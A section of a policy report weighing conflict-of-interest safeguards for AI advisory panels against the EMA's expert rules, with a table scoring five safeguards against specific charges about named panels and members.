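### The cost in expertise, and what each safeguard would have caught

The main objection to strict rules is that they exclude the people who know most. EFPIA, the federation of European drug companies, warned that a strict reading of the EMA's new policy could worsen "significant workforce challenges", according to Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. In its own submission, EFPIA (2024) supported the aim of balancing impartiality against expertise, but its members also benefit when experts who have worked with them can serve. The four people who had to give something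 up in 2025 are some evidence that the burden was small, but they do not include anyone who decided not to apply.

The EMA can also draw on 5,276 registered experts, far more than any government has for frontier AI. If governments had applied the EMA's ban on current jobs, consulting and shares to AI companies, the effect would have varied widely. The 2018 commission could have lost up to seven of its 15 members, PCAST could lose up to 11 of its 13, and the UN panel would lose at least six of its 40. In California, the ban would have removed Fei-Fei Li and any co-author with AI shares that the report did not disclose. It would have removed none of the EU's 13 chairs if, as the Commission said, they had no financial interests.

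The loss would therefore be greatest where politicians had deliberately chosen executives and investors, but those panels could still have called them as expert witnesses. A witness can describe an attack on a data centre as well as a member can. Witnesses are less useful for spotting questions that nobody has thought to ask, and a chief executive with no say in the result might not attend. Even so, the White House could get most of what it says it needs from Jensen Huang without making him an author.

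POGO's proposal would have far greater drawbacks. It would disqualify anyone who, in the previous ten years, had a relationship that could influence their work or the public's view of their objectivity, unless the Academies published an exception. In AI, this would disqualify most people who had worked at or consulted for a lab, or taken a grant from a foundation with a position on regulation. Governments would have to publish exceptions for nearly every member, and readers would stop paying attention to the exceptions.

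The table applies five safeguards to the main charges in the AI cases. "Exposed" means the public or the commissioning government would have learned of the problem in time to act. "Prevented" means the safeguard would have removed the cause. The exclusion rule is the EMA's ban, applied to AI companies. A balanced panel may outvote a member with a financial conflict, but the conflict remains, so the table counts balance as a miss in those cases.

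| Charge | Published declarations | Exclusion for current company interests | Balanced membership | Published comments, replies and dissents | Notice of planned jobs and limits on later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt had AI investments unknown to the public | Exposed | Prevented | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Gladstone recommended training of a kind it sold | Exposed | Prevented, if the rule covered the firm's own business | Missed | Missed | Prevented, by a temporary bar on selling it |
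| Gladstone's authors were convinced of the danger beforehand | Exposed, if they had to list opinions | Missed | Prevented | Exposed, if officials had objected | Missed |
| Beall launched a super PAC on publication day | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Exposed, possibly delayed |
| Li's company had investors who opposed SB 1047 | Known to the press, but now also in the report | Prevented | Missed | Exposed any comments from her investors | Missed |
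| The EU's consultants had ties to the companies | Exposed, if consultants had to declare | Prevented | Missed | Exposed any misleading summary | Missed |
| Developers had separate access to the EU's chairs | Missed | Missed | Missed | Exposed | Missed |
| Bengio's roles and grants overlapped | Exposed in one place | Missed, because LawZero is a non-profit | Missed, because each panel looks only at itself | Missed | Missed |
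| UN panel members had ties to donors who financed AI companies | Exposed, if members itemised grants | Missed, if the ties were only grants | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The UN panel stressed frontier risks over everyday harms | Exposed, if they had to list opinions | Missed | Missed, because the panel was already broad | Exposed how members chose | Missed |
| Snabe chairs Siemens while advising on industrial AI | Already public | Prevented | Missed, because there is only one envoy | Exposed any requests from Siemens | Missed |
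| PCAST's executives will assess their own industry | Mostly public already | Prevented | Prevented an industry majority | Exposed any disagreement | Missed |
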